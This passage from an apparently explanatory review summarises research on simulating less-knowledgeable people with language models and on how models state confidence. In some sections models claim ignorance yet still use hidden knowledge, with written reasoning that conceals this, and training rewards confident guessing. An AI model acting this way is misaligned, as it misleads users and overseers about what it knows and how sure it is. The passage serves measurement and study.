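Matching the pupils' average score isn't enough, just as subtracting 14 points from every confidence score corrects only the average. Balog and Bakken changed the models' right answers to wrong ones at random until their average equaled the pupils'. Which questions were hard for the simulated pupils still barely matched which were hard for the real ones, with a rank correlation below 0.1.

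### Taking the text away

Their remedy limits what the model can see, based on the idea that young readers can hold only a few pieces of information in mind. It works in two steps:

1. The model reads the text and writes down at most four facts from it. The prompt tells it not to answer any questions yet.
2. The program deletes the text. The model sees the question and its own list of facts, and has to answer from those alone.

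A second version imitates a child who reads the question first and then searches the text for the answer. Here, the model sees the question during the first step but can write down only two facts.

| Distance from the pupils' average, in points | Fifth-grader prompt only | Four facts, question unseen | Two facts, question seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.5 | 3.1 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.9 | 3.7 | 23.8 |
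| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.8 | 9.1 | 28.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1 | 9.6 | 22.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 26.9 | 12.4 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.7 | 12.9 | 27.1 |

The four-fact limit removes more than half of the gap in every model. The two-fact limit removes much less of it, because a capable model that has seen the question will usually write down the two facts that answer it.

Neither version is good at predicting which questions children find hard. Question difficulty correlated at 0.90 between the two halves of the real pupils, but between pupils and models the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.38 with four facts and 0.29 to 0.46 with two. The four-fact models had the most realistic average scores, yet they predicted difficulty less well than random guessing, which reached 0.41. Guessing probably did this well because a guesser gets half of the true-or-false questions right but rarely ticks every box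 correctly on the questions with several answers, which the children also found hardest.

Which facts the model keeps seems to matter little. When the researchers had two of the models list twelve facts and then kept four at random, the results were about as good. So Balog and Bakken claim only that limiting how much information the model has makes the scores more realistic. They don't claim to reproduce how a child reads, since a real ten-year-old may remember an irrelevant detail or get a fact wrong, while the model writes an accurate list.

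The limit works because the information is actually missing from the prompt. A program can delete answers that are in a text, but editing the prompt can't remove facts the model learned in training.

### What each constraint adds

In *KnowledgeGain*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) tried to simulate readers who learn about as much from a science news story as people do. They added constraints one at a time, which roughly shows what each contributes. Thirty undergraduates answered questions about recent research before and after reading about it, and could always choose "I don't know".

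Each simulated reader had one of five personas, which the researchers based on how the students had behaved. For example, one persona gives up unless the answer is obvious, and another guesses quickly and confidently. The memory limit resembles Balog and Bakken's. The model writes a short summary of what the reader remembers, then answers from the summary. Finally, the model writes a probability for every option, including "I don't know", and the program draws one option at random according to those probabilities.

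| Each row adds to the one above | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Personas | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% |
| Memory limit | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% |
| "I don't know" option | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% |
| Random draw from stated probabilities | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Human readers | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% |

The personas lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. This may understate their effect, because several of them tell the model to choose "I don't know" in certain cases, and the researchers hadn't added that option yet. Each step's contribution depends on the order in which they added the steps.

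The "I don't know" option brought the share of right answers closer to the human figure but moved the share of wrong answers further from it. If the other answers stayed the same, the model declined about 62% of the questions it would have got wrong and 32% of those it would have got right. It was therefore fairly good at choosing which questions to decline, and 86% of the answers it still gave were correct, compared with 46% for human readers who chose an answer. With this option, the model behaves like a cautious, well-informed reader, whereas many of the real readers were mistaken and didn't realize it.

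The random draw produces more wrong answers and makes the totals resemble the human students' totals. They agree partly because the researchers based the personas on these students and tuned the simulator to match their answers. The simulator also matches the students much less closely on individual questions than on totals. The correlation between simulated and human learning was 0.27 before the random draw and 0.26 after it. Soós and colleagues recommend using the simulator to compare drafts during development, not to replace human readers.

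Another way to control the errors is to decide outside the model whether each answer will be wrong. In *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026), a graph stores the probability that a student has mastered each piece of knowledge. For each question, the program draws at random whether the student knows each piece that the question requires. This determines whether the answer will be right and, if not, which gap caused the mistake. The model's own knowledge then doesn't affect the score, but someone has to work out in advance which pieces of knowledge every question requires.

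### Denying knowledge and still using it

Knowledge leakage occurs when facts that a model knows, but the person it is playing could not, influence its answers. This can happen even when the model claims not to know those facts. Leakage is much harder to detect in an opinion survey, where no answer is wrong, than on a test with right answers, where an implausibly high score reveals it.

In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can answer as someone who knows less than it does. They paired obscure but real supplements, skincare ingredients, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organizations with similar-looking invented names, such as "Psyllyer humb" for the supplement psyllium husk. They discarded 697 of 1,158 invented names because at least one of the tested models claimed to recognize them. A model playing a persona who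 knows neither the real item nor the invented one should rate both about the same.

The experiment had 145,560 trials with five models, two from Google's Gemini 3.5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. The models answered as personas with little knowledge of the subject and rated each item on a 7-point scale, for example for how safe it seemed. In the main condition, the prompt also stated that the persona had never heard of the item. Of the real items, 88 had a favorable record, such as evidence of a benefit, and 90 had an unfavorable one.

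In a separate check, the researchers asked two of the models whether the persona knew the item. When the prompt included the statement of ignorance, neither model claimed to know a real item in 96 answers each. Yet in the rating experiment, personas with the same statement rated the favorable items 0.32 points higher than their twins (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.41). The difference ranged from 0.19 to 0.41 across the five models, and 72 of the 88 favorable items scored above their twins.

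The 0.32-point effect is modest compared with the gap for expert personas, which were allowed to use what the model knows and rated favorable items at least 2.8 points above unfavorable ones. But it could easily change which of two similar products scores higher in a simulated survey, and asking the persona what it knows wouldn't reveal the problem.

The unfavorable items showed opposite effects in different categories. The personas rated the real items 0.36 points below their twins for household chemicals and food additives, where the question was close to the documented problem, but 0.44 points above them for brands and civic organizations, where the question was less direct. Because these effects offset each other, the overall average of 0.08 points above the twins, which is not distinguishable from zero, does not rule out leakage.

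Lee and colleagues separate two possible influences with a pair of formulas. Let d₊ be the average difference between real items and twins for favorable items, and d₋ the same difference for unfavorable ones:

F = (d₊ + d₋) / 2

S = (d₊ − d₋) / 2

F is the part of the difference that is the same for both groups, as it would be if a real name simply seemed more familiar. S is the part that depends on whether the facts are good or bad. For household chemicals, d₊ was 0.285 and d₋ was −0.565:

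F = (0.285 − 0.565) / 2 = −0.140

S = (0.285 + 0.565) / 2 = 0.425

The ratings mostly followed the chemicals' actual records, which the personas were not supposed to know about. For brands, d₊ was 0.505 and d₋ was 0.631, which gives an F of 0.568 and an S of −0.063. Personas were more willing to buy from real companies than from invented ones, whatever the real companies' records.

This interpretation holds only if familiarity affects both groups equally and good and bad facts have equal and opposite effects. The researchers also grouped the subjects by question type only after seeing the overall result, and the groups differ in their items as well as their questions, so the directness of the question may not be what reversed the effect.

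The main finding has limits too. No real people with little knowledge rated the items, so the size of the difference between the models' answers and theirs is unknown. Someone who had never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer it to "Psyllyer humb", because "husk" is a word and suggests a plant. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such clues in the names may explain some of the gap. They used only one twin per item and screened the twins with the same models they tested. But anyone running a simulated survey can use the same method by adding invented items to the questionnaire and, for each type of question, comparing their ratings with those of the real items.

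### Forecasting as if the future were unknown

Forecasting provides a similar test, and the outcomes show how much the knowledge helped. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions about past events. The outcomes of 201 were known before the models' training data ended, while the other 276 came later, so the models could not have seen them. The prompt told the models to use only what people knew before January 1, 2023, and to state a probability.

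If the instruction worked fully, the models would do equally well on both sets. It closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores overall, including 91% on business questions and 33% on politics and world events. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

To check whether the later questions were simply harder, the researchers compared two models on questions resolved in the last three months of 2024, before the end of DeepSeek-V3.2's training data but after the end of GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek's Brier score was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions resolved after both models' training data ended. The comparison involves only two models, but difficulty can't easily explain the gap, since both answered the same questions.

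Reading the models' reasoning wouldn't have revealed that their forecasts still drew on knowledge from after the date limit. With the limit in the prompt, more than 98% of the written reasoning didn't mention anything later. The three reasoning models mentioned later information least often but had the largest remaining gap, 0.097 compared with 0.067 for the others when all of them reasoned in writing.

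### Does stated confidence match the profile?

None of these experiments tested whether a model with a knowledge profile states a suitable level of confidence in its answers. Lu and Wang recorded only answers and reasons, and Lee and colleagues' ratings are opinions about products. Balog and Bakken report an "expected calibration error", but it compares the success rates of real and simulated pupils on questions of similar difficulty. In *KnowledgeGain*, the model writes probabilities, but the researchers used them to sample answers and didn't check how often options given, say, 60% were right.

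The forecasting study comes closest to testing this, because it scored the probabilities that models stated when their knowledge was supposed to stop at a certain date. However, it limited their knowledge by date rather than by a person's profile, and the Brier score it used measures how close the probabilities were to what happened. A low score, which means accurate forecasts, was a sign of failure in this study because the models could forecast that well only by using outcomes they were supposed to ignore.

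*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on how models monitor their own thinking, cites a study that compared simulated beginners with recordings of real students thinking aloud. The simulated beginners' reasoning was too coherent and sounded too confident. This finding is about tone, so it doesn't show whether numerical confidence ratings from the simulated beginners would have matched their accuracy.

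A future test would also need a target for the simulated beginner's confidence. If the beginner gets 40% of the answers right, 40% confidence would be well calibrated. But Moore and Healy found that real beginners often overestimate themselves on hard questions, so a realistic one might say 60%. A teacher who wants to practice on a student who is sure of a wrong answer needs that realistic overconfidence, but someone who wants to know which answers to trust needs the calibrated figure.

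## Does the wording of the confidence question change the number reported?

Yes, a model's stated confidence depends on the scale in the prompt and on whether the prompt asks for a number or a phrase, even when the answer stays the same. Small changes to a numerical request matter less, especially in larger models, but can still move individual ratings by several points.

### A scale of 101 numbers, three of them in regular use

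Most researchers ask models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) examined which of those numbers six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, use. The models answered about 3,100 questions on academic subjects, grade-school math and common misconceptions, and rated their confidence in each answer.

Each model's three most common confidence ratings made up 78% to 92% of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a rating of 100, but only 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, and 85% of those answers were right.

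This clustering makes the ECE unstable, because a small change in the bins can move a large share of the answers from one bin to another. For the same answers and ratings, GPT-5.2's ECE on the academic questions was 0.082 with ten equal-width bins and 0.051 with ten bins that each held the same number of answers.

Dai and Wang then tried scales that ended at 5, 10, 20 and 50. To compare them, they used meta-d′ ("meta-d-prime"), a measure from psychologists' research on how well people judge their own perceptions. It starts with a cutoff, such as 90%, and treats every rating above it as high confidence. H is the share of right answers with high confidence, and F is the share of wrong answers with high confidence. In the simple form that Dai and Wang give:

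meta-d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. If a model reports high confidence on 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, meta-d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. If the two shares are equal, meta-d′ is zero. The conversion is meant to give the same result wherever the cutoff for high confidence lies, so a model shouldn't score higher just by being more confident about everything. Meta-d′ therefore measures discrimination, as the AUROC does.

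Metacognitive efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′, which normally measures performance on the task itself. A value of 1 means the confidence ratings reflect all the information that went into the answers. Dai and Wang calculate both meta-d′ and d′ from the confidence ratings, so their ratio doesn't have quite its usual meaning.

| Metacognitive efficiency | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
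| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The 0–20 scale performed best for all six models and for a seventh, Llama 3 8B, added as a check, but the gains were small. GPT-5.2's meta-d′ rose from 1.84 to 1.92. With a confidence cutoff halfway between the averages for right and wrong answers, this would raise the share of wrong answers caught from 82% to 83%. The largest gain, in Qwen3-30B, would raise that share by about two percentage points.

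GPT-5.2's ECE also fell, from 0.08 to 0.05, but this could be because it has a habitual answer on each scale. A model that usually writes 95 out of 100 might write 18 out of 20 instead, lowering its reported confidence from 95% to 90% without making it better at telling which answers are wrong.

Round numbers probably dominate because they are common in training text. When Llama 4 Maverick chose a rating from 0 to 100, multiples of five received 92% of the probability, compared with 67% on the 0–20 scale.

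Models still favor multiples of five when the scale makes them awkward to use. Multiples of five made up 94% of GPT-5.2's ratings on the usual scale, 72% on a scale from 14 to 86, and 58% on a scale from 3 to 38. On the 3 to 38 scale, 9% of GPT-5.2's ratings and 21% of Qwen3-30B's fell well outside the permitted range. When the scale was narrowed to 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence at all, models' ratings stayed bunched near the top, and GPT-5.2's efficiency fell from 0.92 to 0.69.

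Giving GPT-5.2 the persona of a calibrated forecaster hardly changed its efficiency, and the advantage of the 0–20 scale stayed the same.

Some of the paper's numbers are hard to believe. It reports that GPT-5.2 got only 78% of the problems right on a grade-school math test that much older models got almost entirely right, and some of its averages don't match its results for the separate tests. Errors of this size wouldn't explain the strong clustering on round numbers, but they might explain the small advantage of the 0–20 scale, so that advantage needs to be replicated before anyone treats it as settled.

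### Rewording the request

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of rewording the prompt for confidence with that of rewording the prompt for the answer. They used four sets of factual questions and 11 models, most of them open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters. After a model answered a question, they used a second prompt to ask how likely the answer was to be right.

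Rewording the confidence prompt changed a model's reported confidence more than rewording the answer prompt did. The average standard deviation across wordings was about 8.7 percentage points for the confidence prompt and 1.4 for the answer prompt. The corresponding robustness scores, defined as 1 minus the average standard deviation, were 0.913 and 0.986.

The 1.4-point figure is low partly because of the design. The researchers compared only answers with the same meaning, so the model saw nearly the same text each time it had to rate its confidence. The 8.7-point figure covers seven confidence prompts:

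- Three asked for a probability, from 0 to 1, from 0% to 100%, or from 0 to 10.
- Two replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty".
- Two offered 13 phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", either as a plain list or as lettered options.

Reported confidence was more similar among the numerical prompts than between them and the lists of phrases. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were the least stable, especially with the lettered options.

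Some of the variation comes from how the researchers converted phrases into numbers. They counted "almost certain" as 95%, so a model that gives 100% when asked for a number drops at least five points when it must choose a phrase. The "certainty" prompt, as printed, also specifies a number between 0 and 10, although the paper describes the scale as 0 to 1. So 8.7 points probably overestimates the effect of changing a word or two.

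In *Look It Up*, Kale (2026) tested a much smaller change on two larger models. One prompt asked them to rate their confidence in the answer between 0 and 1, and the other asked them to accompany the answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Over 100 factual questions, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.84 and 0.86 when the models could search the web.

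Wording could still change the overall level of confidence despite these correlations, because a correlation stays the same when every rating shifts by the same amount. Suppose one wording produces ratings of 90%, 80%, 60% and 50% for four answers, and another produces 76%, 66%, 46% and 36%. Every rating is 14 points lower, the same blanket cut as in the earlier worked example, yet the correlation is a perfect 1. Kale gives only the correlations, which don't show whether the level changed.

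A correlation of 0.85 also leaves room for sizable differences on individual answers. If both wordings give the same average and the same standard deviation s, and their correlation is r, then:

typical difference = s × √(2 × (1 − r))

With a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.85, the typical difference is about 11 points. Kale's result is therefore compatible with Xia and colleagues' finding, even though one suggests stability and the other instability.

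Two wordings that produce highly correlated confidence scores are nearly interchangeable for deciding which answers to check first. But if every answer below 80% goes to a human reviewer, the choice of wording may matter, because one wording may produce higher scores overall and so send fewer answers to review. The threshold has to be set using the exact prompt that will be in use.

### Is stated or token confidence closer to the truth?

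Studies disagree on whether a model's stated confidence is better than confidence based on its probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that post-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their answer probabilities, estimated by sampling repeated answers. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) found that confidence based on token probabilities was better, particularly on less common questions.

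Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that the result can depend on the text that comes before the answer when the researcher reads its probability, which some papers don't report. When asked "What is the capital of France?", a chat model may respond "The capital of France is Paris." The probability that its response begins with "Paris" is then low, however sure the model is of the fact. If the prompt instead asks for only a short guess, "Paris" is the obvious first word.

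Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, for 20 combinations. Each model wrote a short guess and a probability in a single response, using Tian and colleagues' prompt. Kim and Kang then kept the guess, stated confidence and grade fixed, and measured the token confidence of the same guess when it followed different texts. For guesses of several tokens, they used the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that longer answers wouldn't automatically score lower.

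| Average over 20 combinations | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token confidence, after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token confidence, after the prompt that produced the guess | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence separates correct from incorrect answers better than token probabilities do if the researcher reads the probabilities after the bare question, but worse if the researcher reads them after the original prompt. This change in text moved the AUROC gap between the two kinds of confidence by 0.189 on average, which is more than the original gap of 0.145. It reversed which kind had the higher AUROC in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only reversals too large to be plausibly due to chance.

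The ECE rows for token confidence are almost identical, although the errors behind them are opposite. After the bare question, token confidence averaged 15% and was usually too low. After the original prompt, it averaged 73% and was too high in every combination. The text that gives the better ECE therefore depends on how often the model is right. On ECE too, the better of stated and token confidence changed in 8 combinations.

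Most of the change in AUROC came from the instruction to give a short guess. A prompt with this instruction but no request for confidence was enough for token confidence to do as well as stated confidence. Two researchers who both say they measured token confidence "without a confidence prompt" could therefore get different results if only one of them asked for a short guess, and Kim and Kang ask researchers to print the whole prompt in their papers.

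The problem is much smaller for multiple-choice questions, where the prompt asks for a single-letter answer. On these questions, the AUROC gap moved by only 0.043 on average and the winner never changed. The shift also appeared in open models with up to 72 billion parameters, but Kim and Kang did not test commercial models or models that reason before answering.

Xia and colleagues measured token confidence after the prompt that produced the answer, and their results fit this account. Averaged over the models, token confidence beat stated confidence on ECE and AUROC in all four question sets. In GPT-4o, the only commercial model they tested, stated confidence had a slightly higher AUROC (0.70 compared with 0.68). Neither kind is well calibrated without correction, but for short answers from small open models, token confidence is the better guide to which answers to doubt, provided the researcher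 reads it in the original prompt.

Stated confidence is also weak at separating a right answer from a plausible wrong answer to the same question, which its AUROC of 0.702 doesn't show. In a further test, Kim and Kang put an answer into the prompt and had the model write only the probability. (The prompt didn't name an author for the answer, since naming one has effects of its own.) The right answer received just 5.6 points more confidence than the wrong one. It received more in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%. Counting ties as half, as the AUROC does, gives a score of 0.55.

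The difference between 0.55 and 0.702 suggests that stated confidence mostly tracks how hard the question looks. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, an estimate based only on each question's difficulty reached an AUROC of 0.83. Such an estimate helps a user decide which questions to check, but not which of two competing answers to the same question to believe.

A model's confidence can depend more on how an answer is written than on whether it is right. TriviaQA lists several acceptable forms of each answer. When the standard form differed from the first alternative listed, it received 15 points more confidence, although both were correct.

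### Does a model's "probably" have a stable meaning?

Models often express confidence in words without any scale, as in "I'm fairly sure it's Paris". These epistemic markers could be useful even if models don't use them as people do. If answers with "fairly sure" were right 80% of the time on every subject, a user could learn that and rely on it.

In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested whether epistemic markers, the words a model uses to express certainty or doubt, consistently indicate how accurate its answers are. They defined a marker's meaning as the accuracy of the answers in which the model used it. They measured this on one part of a question set, then used it to predict accuracy on another part of the same set or on a different set. The experiment covered seven models, including GPT-4o, and seven question sets on subjects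 such as law, medicine and general knowledge.

Within a question set, the predictions had an average calibration error of 8%. Across sets, the error was 18%, slightly worse than the 17% for confidence the models stated as numbers. The 8% figure makes markers look better than they are, because the researchers used graded answers to learn each marker's meaning but not to correct the confidence numbers.

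How often answers with a marker such as "probably" were right depended heavily on how hard the questions were. The correlation between a marker's accuracy and the model's overall accuracy on the question set averaged 0.76, so "probably" went with right answers more often on easy sets than on hard ones. The ranking of markers by accuracy was also unstable, with a rank correlation between sets that averaged only 0.21. Knowing that "likely" went with higher accuracy than "I think" on one set was therefore little help in predicting their order on another. More accurate models used markers more consistently, and GPT-4o's error across sets was 12%.

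Liu and colleagues also criticize models for rarely having a marker with accuracy below 10%. This seems unfair, because all the questions were yes-or-no or multiple choice, so random guessing would score above 10%.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, repeated the exercise with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 question sets. They compared markers with how well the model's repeated answers agreed, not with accuracy. A marker could therefore match that agreement and still mislead a user, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

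The markers again predicted agreement much less accurately on new question sets. Predictions were off by 8 to 16 percentage points within a set and by 12 to 29 across sets. GPT-5's error grew from 11 to 26 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's grew only from 8 to 12, but its markers all went with similar levels of agreement, which makes agreement easier to predict on new questions. In general, larger models used markers more consistently but didn't distinguish more sharply between them.

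The order of the markers looks much more stable than in the 2025 study, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68 in 11 of the 13 models, but much of that stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Liu and Cohan counted the absence of any hedge as a marker. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it didn't fall in every model.

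The models in this experiment had instructions to hedge when uncertain. A user who gives a similar instruction can treat a hedge as a reason to check the answer, but can't infer much from whether the model wrote "probably" or "I'm fairly sure".

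## Why do models overrate their own answers?

Post-training makes models overconfident, and they become more so when a chat presents the answer as their own. The evidence for both causes is good, although most of it comes from small open models. Researchers have also found that some models barely consider their answer when they rate it, and have located parts of small models that raise the ratings. Of these causes, the only one a prompt can clearly change is whether the answer is presented as the model's own.

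### What post-training and the chat format each add

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared three versions of each of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families: the base model, the post-trained model without its chat template, and the post-trained model with it. They gave every version the same MMLU questions and recorded its token confidence in each of the four answer options.

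| Average of six models | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.06 |
| Post-trained, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.19 |
| Post-trained, with chat template | 72.9% | 0.22 |

Post-training added 13 points to the ECE and the chat template added about 3 more, while both raised accuracy slightly. The increase from post-training varied widely across models, with 32 points in Gemma 3 4B but only 2 in Llama 3.1 70B, and within each family it was smaller for the larger model.

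Base models' stated confidence is much less well calibrated than their token confidence. When asked for a percentage, base models already had an average ECE of 0.39, which rose to 0.55 after post-training and 0.61 with the chat template. So post-training accounts for most of the error in token confidence, but adds to an already large error in stated confidence. Base models may rate answers poorly because they have had little practice at it.

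### Ownership bias

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own. They tested this by putting the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's. In the first version, the user then asked how confident the model was that "your answer" was correct. In the second, the user gave both the question and the answer in one message and asked about "the answer".

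| Average of six post-trained models | P(True) | Percentage | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra confidence in "own" answers, in points | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| ECE, answer in the assistant's turn | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| ECE, answer in the user's turn | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| ECE of the base models, for comparison | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

This extra confidence is ownership bias. Sycophancy would produce the opposite, because a model that flattered its users would rate their answers higher than its own.

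The remedy is to present the answer as the user's when asking the model for its confidence. This lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) by 10 to 26 points, depending on the method. When models rated their confidence in words, it also made the post-trained models better calibrated than the base models. Users can do this by pasting the question and answer into a new chat.

It barely improved the calibration of Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence on MMLU, where the ECE fell by 2.0 points for confidence given as percentages and 2.5 points for confidence given in words, neither a significant change. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it lowered the same model's ECE by 9 to 25 points. It also lowered the ECE of GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, by 8 to 11 points on MMLU.

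In the MMLU experiment, the researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's turn, so the "own" answers weren't really the models' own, and three-quarters of them were wrong. With so many wrong answers, lower ratings improve the ECE almost automatically. The remedy lowered average confidence by 18.1 points and the ECE by 17.9 for percentages, and by 26.8 and 26.1 for words. Subtracting the same amount from every rating would have had much the same effect.

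Even with the remedy, the percentages had an average Brier score of 0.35, worse than the 0.19 from giving every option 25%. The study doesn't report AUROC. One group of wrong answers received ratings near zero when they appeared in the user's turn but up to 60% in the assistant's, which hints at a more selective effect.

The two prompts differ in wording as well as position, so the word "your" may explain part of the gap. But the Google DeepMind experiment with city latitudes supports the same conclusion, and it used answers the model had actually given.

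The label seems to matter more than the content. When Kim and Kang named no author, models gave their own wrong answers only 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answers to the same questions. Kim and Kang suggest that this small preference may arise because the answer agrees with what the model already believes. Such agreement could also explain why models gave some spellings of a right answer more confidence than others. The favored spelling matched the model's own correct answer in 77% of cases, and the other spelling did in 18%.

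Models are still very overconfident when the label is removed. Only one of four options can be right, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. With the answers in the user's turn, the total averaged between 135% and 243%, depending on the method.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin propose that models overrate their own answers because of suggestibility, a tendency to accept a claim just because it is in the prompt. In their example, a model gives 90% confidence that Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 90% that he was born in 1990. If they are right, any prompt that asks about a single answer will raise the model's confidence in that answer, no matter who the prompt says wrote it.

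### Do reward models favor confident responses?

Ownership bias can't explain the harm that post-training does without a chat template. The reward model, which scores responses during post-training, may explain this harm. The reward model learns from examples of which of two responses people preferred.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether stated confidence alone affects these scores. They made two copies of the same response and added a high confidence rating (7 to 10) to one and a low rating (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, whether the response was good or bad.

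How much this bias contributes to overconfidence in practice is less clear. In two pairs of models, ratings on a 10-point scale were spread out before this kind of training and bunched near the top after it. Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary reward training worsens calibration, but their detailed results for Llama3-8B mostly show the opposite. The ECE fell in nine of twelve comparisons, partly because accuracy rose. On GSM8K with written reasoning, for example, accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, so high ratings were more often justified. When Mistral-7B answered directly, its ECE rose on five of six question sets, but by less than two points each time.

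Better evidence comes from a variant of the training in which the researchers kept the biased reward model but added a request for a confidence rating to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts. In nine of twelve comparisons, Llama3-8B then had a higher ECE than before any reward training. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, its ECE rose from 0.46 to 0.55 with direct answers. The bias may harm calibration most when training prompts ask for ratings, because only then can the model earn a higher score by stating higher confidence.

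Leng and colleagues also tried to correct the reward. One of their two methods scores the response without its confidence rating, then adjusts the score:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (c − 0.5)

Here r is the response's score, the average is a running average of recent scores, and c is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the reward if the response scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 if it scores one point below.

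Compared with ordinary reward training, this lowered Llama3-8B's average ECE from 0.41 to 0.33 with direct answers, while average AUROC went from 0.55 to 0.54. The model's stated confidence was lower, but it was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Does grading reward guessing?

Another explanation, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues take from Kalai and colleagues (2025), is that training favors giving an answer, even a wrong one, over saying "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that learns from these scores should always guess.

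This fits how often several leading models guess on questions they can't answer. It explains why a model answers, but not why it gives the answer a 90% chance of being right. This scoring ignores the stated confidence, so training doesn't reward the model for making it accurate.

Developers can change that by scoring the number too. The method in *When Words Fall Short* (2026), which builds on earlier work, adds a term like the Brier score to the reward for correct answers. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the average penalty is:

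p × (1 − c)² + (1 − p) × c²

The average penalty is smallest when the model's stated confidence equals its chance of being right. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.57 if the model states 90% and 0.21 if it states 30%. A prompt can describe such a penalty, but the model then has to follow the description without having been trained with that penalty.

### Does the rating depend on the answer?

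Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) argue in *ADVICE* that a main cause of overconfidence is that models largely ignore their answer when they rate their confidence in it. They gave Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B up to 30 different answers to the same trivia question and recorded how likely the model was to choose each confidence rating. For most pairs of answers, the probabilities were nearly identical, though a minority of pairs differed a lot. When they replaced the answer with meaningless filler, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B still mostly gave high ratings.

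Saying that models "largely ignore" their answers is too strong when the answers are obviously wrong. When Kim and Kang supplied answers that belonged to other questions, average confidence was 18%. The 30 answers in the trivia experiment all came from the model itself, so most were probably plausible. Both results are consistent with a model that can check whether an answer is the right kind of answer but has trouble choosing between several of the right kind.

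*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) also reports evidence that models do some evaluation after answering. The researchers tried to predict a model's stated confidence from its internal activity. Activity just after the answer explained about 75% of the variation, compared with about 20% for activity just before the answer's first word. Intervening at the earlier position didn't affect the stated confidence. The researchers conclude that the model assesses how well the answer fits the question in a separate step from producing it.

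Telling a model to consider its answer barely helps. Seo and colleagues compared that instruction with fine-tuning. They trained each model further on 1,000 to 2,000 trivia questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, so that it would rate the right answer higher.

| AUROC | Plain prompt | Told to consider its answer | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
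| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 9B, TriviaQA | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The instruction lowered the ECE by less than six points at most. Fine-tuning hardly changed accuracy but made the ratings much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, even on MMLU, which wasn't part of the training. These models evidently contain usable information about their errors that their ratings don't normally reflect.

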